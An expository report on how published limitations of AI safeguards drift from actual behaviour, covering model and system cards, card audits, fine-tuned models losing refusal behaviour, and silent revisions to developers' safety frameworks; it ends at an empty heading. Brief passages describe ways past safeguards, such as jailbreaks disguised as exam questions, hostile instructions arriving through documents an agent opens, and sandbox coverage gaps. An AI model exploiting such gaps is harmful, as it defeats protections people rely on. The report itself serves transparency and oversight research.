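# Keeping stated limitations of AI safety measures in line with how they behave

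## What safeguard documents claim, and how the claims become false

Companies that build AI systems publish documents about how those systems behave, including safety details such as which requests a chatbot will decline, which files a coding agent can reach, and which languages a content filter can read. Customers, regulators and outside researchers rely on these descriptions because most of them cannot inspect the systems directly. But the systems and the people who use them keep changing after the descriptions are written, so an accurate statement can become false within a few months even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

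A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, uses almost the same definition and includes processes as well as technical measures. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. Others operate outside it. An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks a user's message before the main model responds, and an output filter checks the reply. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. Developers often combine these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors around it.

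*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides safeguards against deliberate misuse into three types by function. System safeguards prevent the AI system from behaving harmfully for someone who has access to it. Access safeguards prevent people who would misuse the system from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

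### Where developers write down the limits

The model card is the oldest of the standard documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, test results and caveats. The card would also list out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). It would include a version field, partly so that readers can match known bugs to the right version.

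Model cards are now routine for models that anyone can download. Hugging Face runs the main public library of such models. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* defines a limitation as a likely failure mode and lists out-of-scope uses under a separate heading. According to its *Model Cards* documentation, the card is a plain text file stored beside the model, and the model's owner can edit it from a web page.

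The large developers publish system cards for their most capable products. These cover a model together with its safeguards and can run to hundreds of pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers three models and the safeguards that the company fitted to each one's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a description of the underlying model alone would not show what Fable declines to do.

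A developer's safety framework is its standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them, and its system cards report whether a given product met the framework's requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the procedure in OpenAI's framework. The company first identifies plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each of them, it then picks safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a threshold each safeguard has to meet.

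The most specific statements tend to be in ordinary product documentation. Microsoft states that it trained and tested its content safety models in eight languages, that the service can work in others but "the quality might vary", and that customers should run their own tests in every case. Anthropic documents the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, in similar detail. The operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands that the agent runs, but the sandbox does not cover the agent's tools for reading and editing files or several kinds of helper program. The sandbox is off by default, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless the user has changed a setting.

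These passages mix two kinds of published statement. A coverage claim describes what a safeguard does, such as that the operating system confines shell commands. A stated limitation describes what a safeguard does not do, or where nobody has tested it. Anthropic's sentence about file tools describes a known gap, and it becomes false once the gap closes. Microsoft's sentence about other languages is vaguer. "Might vary" would still be accurate if filter quality in Polish or Korean rose or collapsed, so readers learn little from it except that they need to test the filters themselves.

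Coverage claims can also be vague. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state what a safeguard must prevent, which attackers they considered and what they assume. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether a later change has made the claim false.

### The layers of a deployed system

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as its trained parameters (also called weights) and its architecture. They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) divide the changes that providers make after release into three layers. Their scorecard grades providers on how they disclose changes.

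| Layer | Examples of a change | How a claim about refusals could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training; distillation (training a smaller model to copy a larger one); quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) | The new weights comply with requests that the old weights declined |
| System | A new system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives the model), filter, routing rule, search component or set of tools | The weights are identical, but a weaker filter lets more requests through |
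| Surface | Different settings in the chat app and in the API, the interface that programmers use; a switch of model in mid-conversation | The developer tested the API, and the reader uses the app |

None of these changes requires a new name. Providers commonly offer a model under two kinds of identifier. A snapshot identifier refers to one fixed, dated version, while an alias is a stable name that the provider may point to different snapshots over time. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) cites Google's documentation, which describes a "latest" alias that moves to each new release, with advance notice. Customers who use such an alias get improvements without rewriting code, but it is harder to find out whether earlier test results still apply.

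Calling a snapshot fixes the model, but the provider can still change the prompt, the filters and the routing. Schmalbach gives an example from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. According to its documentation, OpenRouter can move a request to a fallback model when the first one is down, has hit its rate limit or declines to answer on content-moderation grounds. A developer's claim that its model refuses some request may therefore be true even when a customer with fallbacks switched on gets an answer from another model. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so a careful customer could notice.

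The layers also depend on one another. Developers tune prompts to a particular model's behavior and validate the prompt, the model and the guardrail as a set. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no file records which set they validated. Ordinary software has a lockfile, which records the exact version of every component so that an operator can rebuild an earlier configuration. Without an equivalent, even a developer acting in good faith may struggle to reconstruct the system that a safety document describes.

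### Three routes to drift

Drift is a growing difference between what a published statement says about a system and how the system behaves. It can begin with a change in the system, the statement, or the people who use the system.

**The system changes while the document stays the same.** *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) offers terms for this problem in fairness audits that also apply to safeguards. The temporal validity of a result is the period during which it accurately describes what a model identifier returns. Version drift shortens that period when the provider keeps the same model but changes how it serves it, for instance with a new safety filter or new default settings. Product drift shortens it when the provider replaces the model behind the identifier or withdraws it.

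*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies that build on AI models, warns that providers retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release and do not always publish a changelog when they update a hosted model. Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to do both. A silent update is a change that affects users and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Nothing in a document written before a silent update shows the reader that it is now out of date.

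Safety documents can change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9, 2026, and its changelog begins two days later. Most of the entries are small corrections, but one concerns the card's earlier description of a set of safeguards. OpenAI updated a system card on September 22, 2026. It revised the health benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra, because it had misconfigured the original tests, and added an appendix on two other models.

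Revisions like these make a text more accurate, and the dated entries let a reader see what changed. Edits are dangerous when nobody logs them, or when they change a commitment but are logged as changes in wording. A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

**Users and attackers change.** The requests that reach a filter can change while the filter and its documentation stay the same. Attackers find new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a safeguard), which is why the AI Security Institute advises regular reassessment. Ordinary customers also change the requests when they use a chat model as an agent that opens files and sends orders, or launch it in a country whose language the developer never tested.

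A stated limitation can also become outdated because the safeguard improves. Anthropic's sandbox documentation describes both improvements and reductions in coverage. Before version 2.1.284, the sandbox's network proxy connected to any address an approved hostname led to. It now refuses hostnames that lead only to local addresses on the user's own machine, so a warning about that gap would be out of date. By contrast, before version 2.1.260, strict mode also confined commands that users typed themselves at Claude Code's shell prompt in every session, and it now does so only in some. Anthropic includes version numbers in these notes, so readers can tell which behavior applies to their version.

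Outdated warnings do harm, as outdated promises do. They lead customers to avoid uses that have become safe, or to pay for protection they already have. Readers who have found a few outdated warnings also have less reason to heed those that are still accurate.

### An invented example: the chemistry filter

Suppose a developer runs an input filter in front of a chat model, and publishes a card for the filter with two sentences on it. (The developer, the filter and all the numbers are made up.)

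> In English chat, the filter refuses at least 95% of the hazardous chemistry requests on our list. We have not tested it in other languages or in agents.

The first sentence makes a coverage claim, and the second states two limitations. The list has 400 requests, so the filter must refuse at least 380 for the claim to be true. On release day it refuses 388, or 97%.

First, a change to the system can make a claim false. Three months later, an engineer who wants faster replies sets the filter to read only the user's latest message instead of the whole conversation. Some requests on the list spread the dangerous part over two messages, and these now get through. The filter now refuses 364 of the 400 requests, or 91%, so the coverage claim is false, even though the card, the model's name and the model's weights have not changed.

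Now suppose the engineer never changed the filter, but an editor shortened the card to read, "The filter refuses at least 95% of hazardous chemistry requests." This claim is much broader because it leaves out the list of requests and the restriction to English and chat. The filter behaves as it did on release day, but the developer now appears to claim, without evidence, that the figure also holds in Portuguese, in agents, and for requests not on the list.

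In the last version, the filter and card stay as they were at release, but the way customers use the model changes. One customer connects it to a laboratory's ordering system, where it works as an agent and opens documents from suppliers. These documents can contain dangerous instructions, which the filter misses because it checks only what users type. The card's warning that nobody had tested the filter in agents is still accurate. But if agents have grown from 2% of the traffic to 60%, that warning now applies to most of the product's use.

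Attackers, meanwhile, have learned to disguise their requests as exam questions. The filter still refuses 388 of the 400 listed requests, so the 95% claim is literally true, and a test that reran the list would pass. But most readers would take the claim as a measure of protection against people who want help with dangerous chemistry, and in that sense it is no longer true.

The filter could also improve. Suppose the developer retrains it on German text and finds that it refuses 96% of a translated list. Until someone edits the card, its statement that the developer has not tested other languages is false. A company in Munich that trusts the card may buy a second filter it does not need, and a chemistry teacher there may meet refusals that no published document led her to expect.

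Developers and researchers have proposed or borrowed three remedies. Regression testing means rerunning the tests behind each published statement after every change, much as *AI Assurance* advises companies to revalidate every prompt when the underlying model changes. Mutation adequacy measures how well the tests detect faults. Testers put deliberate faults into copies of the system and count how many the tests catch. A living safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, and its owners revise it whenever the system, its use or the evidence changes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lays out an argument of this type for an AI assistant's safeguards.

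## What audits of model cards find

Most of what researchers know about AI documentation comes from Hugging Face's public library, because anyone can download its model cards in bulk. Audits usually count how many cards include a given kind of information, such as a limitations section, and hardly any check whether the information is true. A card with no limitations section leaves readers uninformed, but it has no stated limitation that could become false. Counts of missing text are therefore good evidence that documentation is neglected, but only indirect evidence that stated limitations have become inaccurate.

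### The first counts

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that only 39.62% of the 55,280 models in the library in July 2022 had a card with anything in it. The study also sorted the contents of 378 randomly chosen cards by hand. About half had a heading for intended use, though often with nothing under it, and 31% had a section on versions. Only one had a section for caveats and recommendations.

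In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used keywords to detect which sections each of 32,111 model cards contained. Developers had filled in the training section on 74.3% of the cards and the limitations section on 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the figure for limitations was 39%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so a typical user was much more likely to find a card than the share of models with cards suggests.

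The same study found that about 30% of limitations sections discussed the training data, 27% discussed weaknesses of the model itself, and 12% contained disclaimers, such as that the model was "not intended for production". No test result could make a disclaimer like that false. Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling. Many new, sparse cards would lower that share even if developers weren't deleting their warnings.

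Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read fewer documents more closely, answering 22 yes-or-no questions about each of 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites. Only 32% of the documents explained when a user should not use the model. The team first tried to judge how accurately and clearly each document described its model's scope, but the raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether the information was present. Most later audits record the same thing.

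### Larger and more recent samples

Cards have become more common since then. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on December 22, 2025, and 67% of them had a card. (Fourteen of the card files turned out to contain model weights instead of text.)

Several newer audits searched for text about risks or limits. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) ran an automatic scanner over every model that looked ready to use, and discarded placeholder text such as "More information needed". *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool to convert the pages of 97,940 models with over 100 downloads into machine-readable inventories, then checked which fields were empty. It lists limitations among the fields that were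 sparse or missing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards for completeness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about models whose trained parameters anyone can download, searched for safety-related keywords in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models.

| Audit | Sample | What counted | Share |
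|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | Text on risks, biases or limitations, without placeholders | 2.2% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards, 2025 | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

The shares range from 2% to 75% mostly because the audits measured different things in different populations. Chakraborti and colleagues included models with no card and did not count boilerplate, while Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular models and counted keywords. The hub-wide figures also give a lot of weight to models that almost nobody uses. Erfan and colleagues began with 2.9 million models, only about 3% of which had more than 100 downloads.

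Someone choosing a well-known model will therefore probably find some safety text on its card, but that text may not be useful. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often give broad disclaimers, such as saying a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures observed or the attacks that weaken the safeguard. Such a warning, like Microsoft's statement that filter quality "might vary", is consistent with almost any behavior.

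A model's popularity is an unreliable guide to the quality of its card. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, describes earlier work in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. But among the top 500 models in their own study, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the amount of governance text. The text varied by developer instead, with cards from Meta and Google using many safety-related terms and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models using few.

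Incentives may explain some of the neglect. In a regression by Chakraborti and colleagues on 7,092 models with openly available training data, the odds that a card documented risks were about 2.5 times as high if it also reported an evaluation. But among 789 models that had competed on a public leaderboard, the odds of documenting risks fell by 53% for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. Developers who compete for rank may see little benefit in disclosing weaknesses, though the correlation can't establish the reason.

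### How a derived model inherits a limitation

A downloaded model, unlike a hosted one, stays the same until the user replaces it. Much of the risk of drift comes instead from derived models. Developers routinely fine-tune a published model (train it further on a narrower set of data) and publish the result under a new name. The documentation for this new model often depends on the original's, even though the two models differ.

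Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family relationships among 1.86 million models. When both a parent model and its derivative had cards, the derivative's card averaged about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half the length. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

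These figures compare different models, so they do not show that anyone cut text from an existing card. A few base models with long cards and thousands of derivatives may also account for much of the average drop. A short card can be adequate if it links to a longer card that still applies, but the longer card may not apply.

Suppose a developer tests a base model and writes on its card that it refuses most requests for malware. Someone else fine-tunes the model on customer-service transcripts, and the training software generates a card for the new model with the training settings, one test score and a link to the base model. The new card doesn't mention malware, so a careful reader follows the link, finds the statement about refusals and applies it to the new model, though nobody has checked whether the new model still refuses. If the second developer instead copies the base model's card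 and changes only the name, the reader finds the same unchecked claim without following a link.

Automatic cards of this kind are common. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, examined 198 cards drawn at random from popular fine-tuned language models and found that 51% used the template that Hugging Face's training software fills in. Derived models also keep 88.4% of their parent's tags on average, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). Many tags record harmless facts such as the language or license, but the figure gives an idea of how much description developers carry over.

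Some developers openly infer their model's limitations from the model it was built on. Liang and colleagues quote this warning from the card for a model built on BERT, an older Google language model: "it may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". That is an honest guess, but further training could have reduced those biases or made them worse.

Readers often can't check an inherited statement because they can't find out where it came from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model they came from. The remaining cards often named only the original ancestor, not the models in between. Chae and colleagues add that developers rarely disclose when they trained a model on another model's outputs or feedback. A model's style of refusing can come from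 such training, and its users would not know which other model's card to read.

Retesting shows that these assumptions can fail. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) ran 15 public benchmarks on models from Hugging Face and compared each derivative with its base model. Six of the seven fine-tuned derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, scored lower than the base model on tests of harmful requests, by up to 14.2 points. The seventh scored 6.2 points higher.

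The reported average drop for this family is 4.9 points, but that figure includes the version of Llama from before its instruction training, which is an ancestor rather than a derivative. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. Leaving it out makes a bigger difference on tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, where the average drop shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.6 and four of the seven derivatives are safer than the base model. In a second family, built on Qwen3-1.7B, the average score on harmful requests did not fall.

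Inherited statements can thus overstate or understate a model's limitations, and one model can get worse in one respect and better in another. A derivative trained for cyber work scored 2 points lower on harmful requests and 16 points higher on cyber misuse. A coding derivative became 12.6 points more willing to answer harmless requests, so a warning about excessive refusals copied from the base model's card would probably have overstated the problem.

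These averages are not estimates for the whole library, because Han and Takahashi favored well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had removed safeguards. They also didn't compare their results with each card's safety claims, so the study shows that behavior changes between parent and child models but not how many cards were false. A single retest might not settle that question either. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety results even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

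### Following the same cards, and rerunning the tests

None of these audits measured drift in the most direct way, which would be to rerun the tests behind the statements on a set of cards, then do so again a year later. Nearly all of them collected their cards on a single date, and most covered only models that anyone can download. They don't cover the documents for most of the leading commercial systems, whose developers also revise their safety policies.

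*An Empirical Framework for Evaluating Semantic Preservation Using Hugging Face* (Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian, 2025) came closest to following cards over time. The researchers used the edit histories of 536 models to track changes in the test scores on their cards. At least one score changed for 89 of the models (16.6%). The reported accuracy of one classifier that estimates age from photographs rose from 18% to 58% over ten days and 13 edits, which looks like a developer recording progress as it happened.

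Jia and colleagues read the scores on model cards without rerunning any tests, so they have too little evidence to treat an unchanged score as a sign that the model still behaves the same way. For example, the card for a popular explicit-image filter, the most-downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data, reported the same 98% accuracy through several edits between November 2023 and May 2025. The model may not have changed, or nobody may have tested it again. Even if the model stayed the same, the images people ran through it may have changed. Jia and colleagues also tracked only performance scores, so their study offers no evidence on whether developers keep their limitations sections current.

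Outsiders who want to rerun a published test often lack the information to do so. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 results that 19 organizations had published for OpenAI's GPT-5. For 202 of them, the publisher had left out the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, the maximum length of a reply, or both. Different testers' scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, so someone who reran that test and missed a published score by ten points could not conclude that the model had changed.

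Even if a model card lists every setting, one score may poorly describe what a user will get. Many organizations follow the training procedure on the card to make their own model, sometimes with their own data, instead of using the published one. Choi and colleagues tested how often this goes wrong for models that detect hallucinations (answers that another AI system has made up). They ran 36 training recipes, each a combination of a base model and an amount of data, 59 times each with different random seeds, for 2,124 runs in total. They counted a run as a failure if the detector scored below 70%. Guessing would score 50%.

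With one recipe, most of the 59 runs scored about 97%, but 12 failed. A model card that reported a typical run would be accurate about that run but would badly mislead anyone who repeated the training. Averages also hid failures. Of the 27 recipes with an average score above 70%, 15 failed more than one time in ten.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. A recipe that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. The chance of having no failures falls below 10% only at 22 runs. Of the 198 randomly chosen cards in the survey, three reported results from more than one run, and none reported how often runs failed.

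Choi and colleagues did not rerun the tests on the cards they had surveyed, so they can't say how many of those scores would hold up. But they did test reusing a procedure that had a perfect record. The procedure, built on BERT, had no failures in 59 runs when the task was to check answers to questions. When they applied it to dialogue, a closely related task, 20 of 29 runs failed. An organization could easily miss a failure like this, because a detector that flags nothing may be broken or may have nothing to find.

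## How frontier developers disclose changes

Frontier developers write at length about safety, so their limitations sections are seldom empty. Readers have a harder time learning what has changed since a document came out. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of safety frameworks with what each developer had published about the revision. Abraham and Bucknall, in the August 2026 scorecard mentioned earlier, checked whether outsiders can tell which model a safety evaluation describes.

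Both audits assessed how well a careful reader can follow changes in what developers publish, and neither tested an AI system. Zhu measured changes in text and excluded system cards because each reports on one system at one time. A developer can keep honoring a commitment after removing it from its framework, or stop honoring one that is still there.

### How Zhu counted silent revisions

Earlier assessments graded frameworks at a single moment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for instance, scored companies against 65 criteria. Zhu instead collected successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions, and Zhu tracked commitments through twelve pairs of them: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver.

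A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether strongly ("must") or weakly ("may"). A Claude language model followed written rules to trace each commitment from the older version to the newer one, producing 710 records. It marked each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or new. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result.

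The model then classified each material change as announced, partially announced or silent, based on the developer's own account of the revision (a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy). A change was announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its topic but not what had happened to it. All other changes were classified as silent.

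Microsoft announced one change to its framework only partially. It used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. The changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", shows that the schedule changed, but not that Microsoft can now wait twice as long.

Zhu calculates two silent revision rates, which treat partial announcements differently. For a revision with M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent:

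> strict rate = (S + P) / M
>
> lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework between the beta version and version 2, released in April 2025. In its account of the changes, OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The strict omission rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is 57% (24 of 42), and the lenient rate, which doesn't, is 24% (10 of 42).

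Item 11 of OpenAI's changelog announces a significant loosening, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. But none of the twelve items mentions a footnote saying that models distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from a model below the framework's "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Readers might well have wanted to know this, since fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests, as Han and Takahashi found when they retested derivatives of Llama.

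These figures cover only one revision of OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

### How much the accounts leave out

Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent by the strict measure and 118 (30%) by the lenient one. The last two columns of the table use the strict measure.

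| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Silent weakenings | Silent strengthenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
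| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |

xAI is missing from the table because Zhu found no account of any of its four revisions, so there was nothing to compare the text with. This has the odd effect that the company that explained least does not affect the overall rate. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

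The rate also depends on whether commitments or sections are counted. If a developer changes five commitments in one section and announces one of them, the other four count as silent. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Counting commitments suits a reader who relies on a particular commitment, while counting sections is closer to the experience of someone who uses the changelog to decide which sections to reread.

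Longer accounts did not reliably disclose a larger share of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and left 67% of the changes unannounced or only partly announced, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and left 48%. Itemized changelogs had a lower strict rate than narrative announcements (61% against 70%), but with only eight revisions, this gap could easily be due to chance.

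Marked-up copies work better because they show every edit. Anthropic has published them for five revisions. Zhu gave these revisions a rate of zero without tracing the changes, then checked one, the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic fully announced only three in its changelog and version history. Readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they loosen or tighten anything. Anthropic published no marked-up copy for version 3.0, which had more material changes than any other revision in the table.

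All of these framework versions were public at some point, so anyone with both the old and new text could compare them to find the "silent" changes. Language models have made that much less work. The omissions mainly affect people who trust the developer's summary or no longer have the old text.

### Language models checked the coding

Zhu designed the coding rules and reviewed 244 of the 710 records after the first pass. In three fresh runs, the model's coding then differed from the existing coding on 249 records. A re-examination followed and reclassified about 80 changes from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate fell from 53% to about 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

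The strict figure is therefore the safer one to quote. It is fairly clear that developers fail to explain most material changes properly, but the number they omit altogether depends on how much credit a coder gives to vague language. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped version 2.2's commitment to delete model weights in certain circumstances. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention deleting weights, but it describes a move toward "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced and later as announced, though many readers would have called it silent.

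Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 records. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Against the final codes, the two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and both scored 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change. These last two scores are based on 33 records, and their margins of error run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

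No second person has coded the sample. The checks show that models given the same rules usually reach similar answers, but those answers could still be wrong, because models from one family may misread a passage in the same way. Anthropic also makes Claude, and its two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that Claude favored Anthropic, but a check by a human coder or a model from another company would be more convincing.

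### Are developers quieter about weaker commitments?

Across all twelve pairs, 306 existing commitments changed materially. Of these, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. xAI, for example, had capped a model's rate of dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark at 50%, and replaced that limit with a general criterion that contains no number. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment if it could not comply with its own safety procedures. In the corresponding passage of version 2.0, it promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

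The 75% figure excludes more than 170 new commitments, so it can give the impression that the frameworks as a whole became much weaker. Adding these to the 76 commitments that developers strengthened gives roughly 250 changes that added or tightened a commitment, compared with 230 that loosened, removed or moved one. Zhu's rules also count a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those 54 mixed cases, the weakened share is 70%. None of these counts is weighted by importance, and a new promise to publish a summary would hardly make up for a lost promise to pause training.

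Developers were also less open about weakenings. By the strict measure, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). If direction made no difference and changes were independent, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. But changes in the same revision are not independent, since the same people usually write about all of them.

There is an innocent explanation for many of these unannounced changes. Zhu borrows it from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the Challenger shuttle disaster described how specialists in a large organization each see only their own part of the work. The people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and miss details that colleagues altered. The data give this explanation considerable support. Developers failed to announce 62% of their new commitments, although they would presumably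 have liked the credit. If weakenings had gone unannounced at the same rate as strengthenings, about 97 of them would have been unannounced instead of 130. The difference of 33 is only 13% of the 252 unannounced changes.

Ordinary inattention does not explain those 33, however, because it should affect good and bad news alike. Zhu thinks decoupling fits better, in which what an organization shows the public drifts away from what it does. That would lead a company to describe the protections it adds and say less about the ones it loosens. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that changelog authors may just be enthusiastic about the new material.

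The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, meaning developers left them out altogether. Most of the gap comes from cases where developers mentioned the topic without explaining the change, which happened with 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

DeepMind's version 3.0, for example, removed a number from one of its thresholds. The old text described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", while the new text refers only to "historical rates". The announcement described the definitions as "sharpened", so its author evidently knew they had changed, and forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the mismatch. Still, "sharpened" may have been a fair description of other definitions.

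The coding rules may also have produced some of the gap. If a developer makes a commitment broader but less binding and announces only that it is broader, Zhu's rules classify the change as a weakening, because it moved in both directions, and as only partially announced, because the announcement leaves out the weakening. A developer that left out half of a strengthening would not be caught in the same way. The comparison of 187 weakenings with 54 strengthenings includes these mixed changes.

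Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but the result is fragile in four of them because they had so few strengthenings. OpenAI's had two, and Anthropic's version 3.0, Microsoft's and Naver's had four each. In each of these four revisions, recoding one strengthening from announced to silent would reverse the result. DeepMind's two revisions provide much firmer evidence, since none of their 23 weakenings was fully announced.

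The study therefore provides strong evidence that developers' accounts are incomplete, moderate evidence that they are vaguer about bad news, and little evidence of deliberate concealment. In any case, readers do better to compare the two versions than to rely on the changelog.

### New files under old names

Developers sometimes replace a document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such documents, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the coding company Magic. Most of the edits were harmless. DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, Anthropic added a link, and Microsoft repaired broken text.

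Both material changes were in one file, version 1.1 of Meta's framework, which the company replaced in March 2025. The original text covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only equaled the frontier was no longer in the stated scope. It also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model. Because both texts are labeled version 1.1, two people could cite that version correctly and disagree about which models it covered.

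Companies can also make old versions hard to find. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main safety policy, has a changelog describing four versions. When Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer on the portal that had hosted them, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

Anthropic keeps a much better record of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One entry reproduces a February 2026 goal to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. It records that Anthropic completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19. Outsiders can therefore compare the original goal with the reported result.

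### Which model did the developer test?

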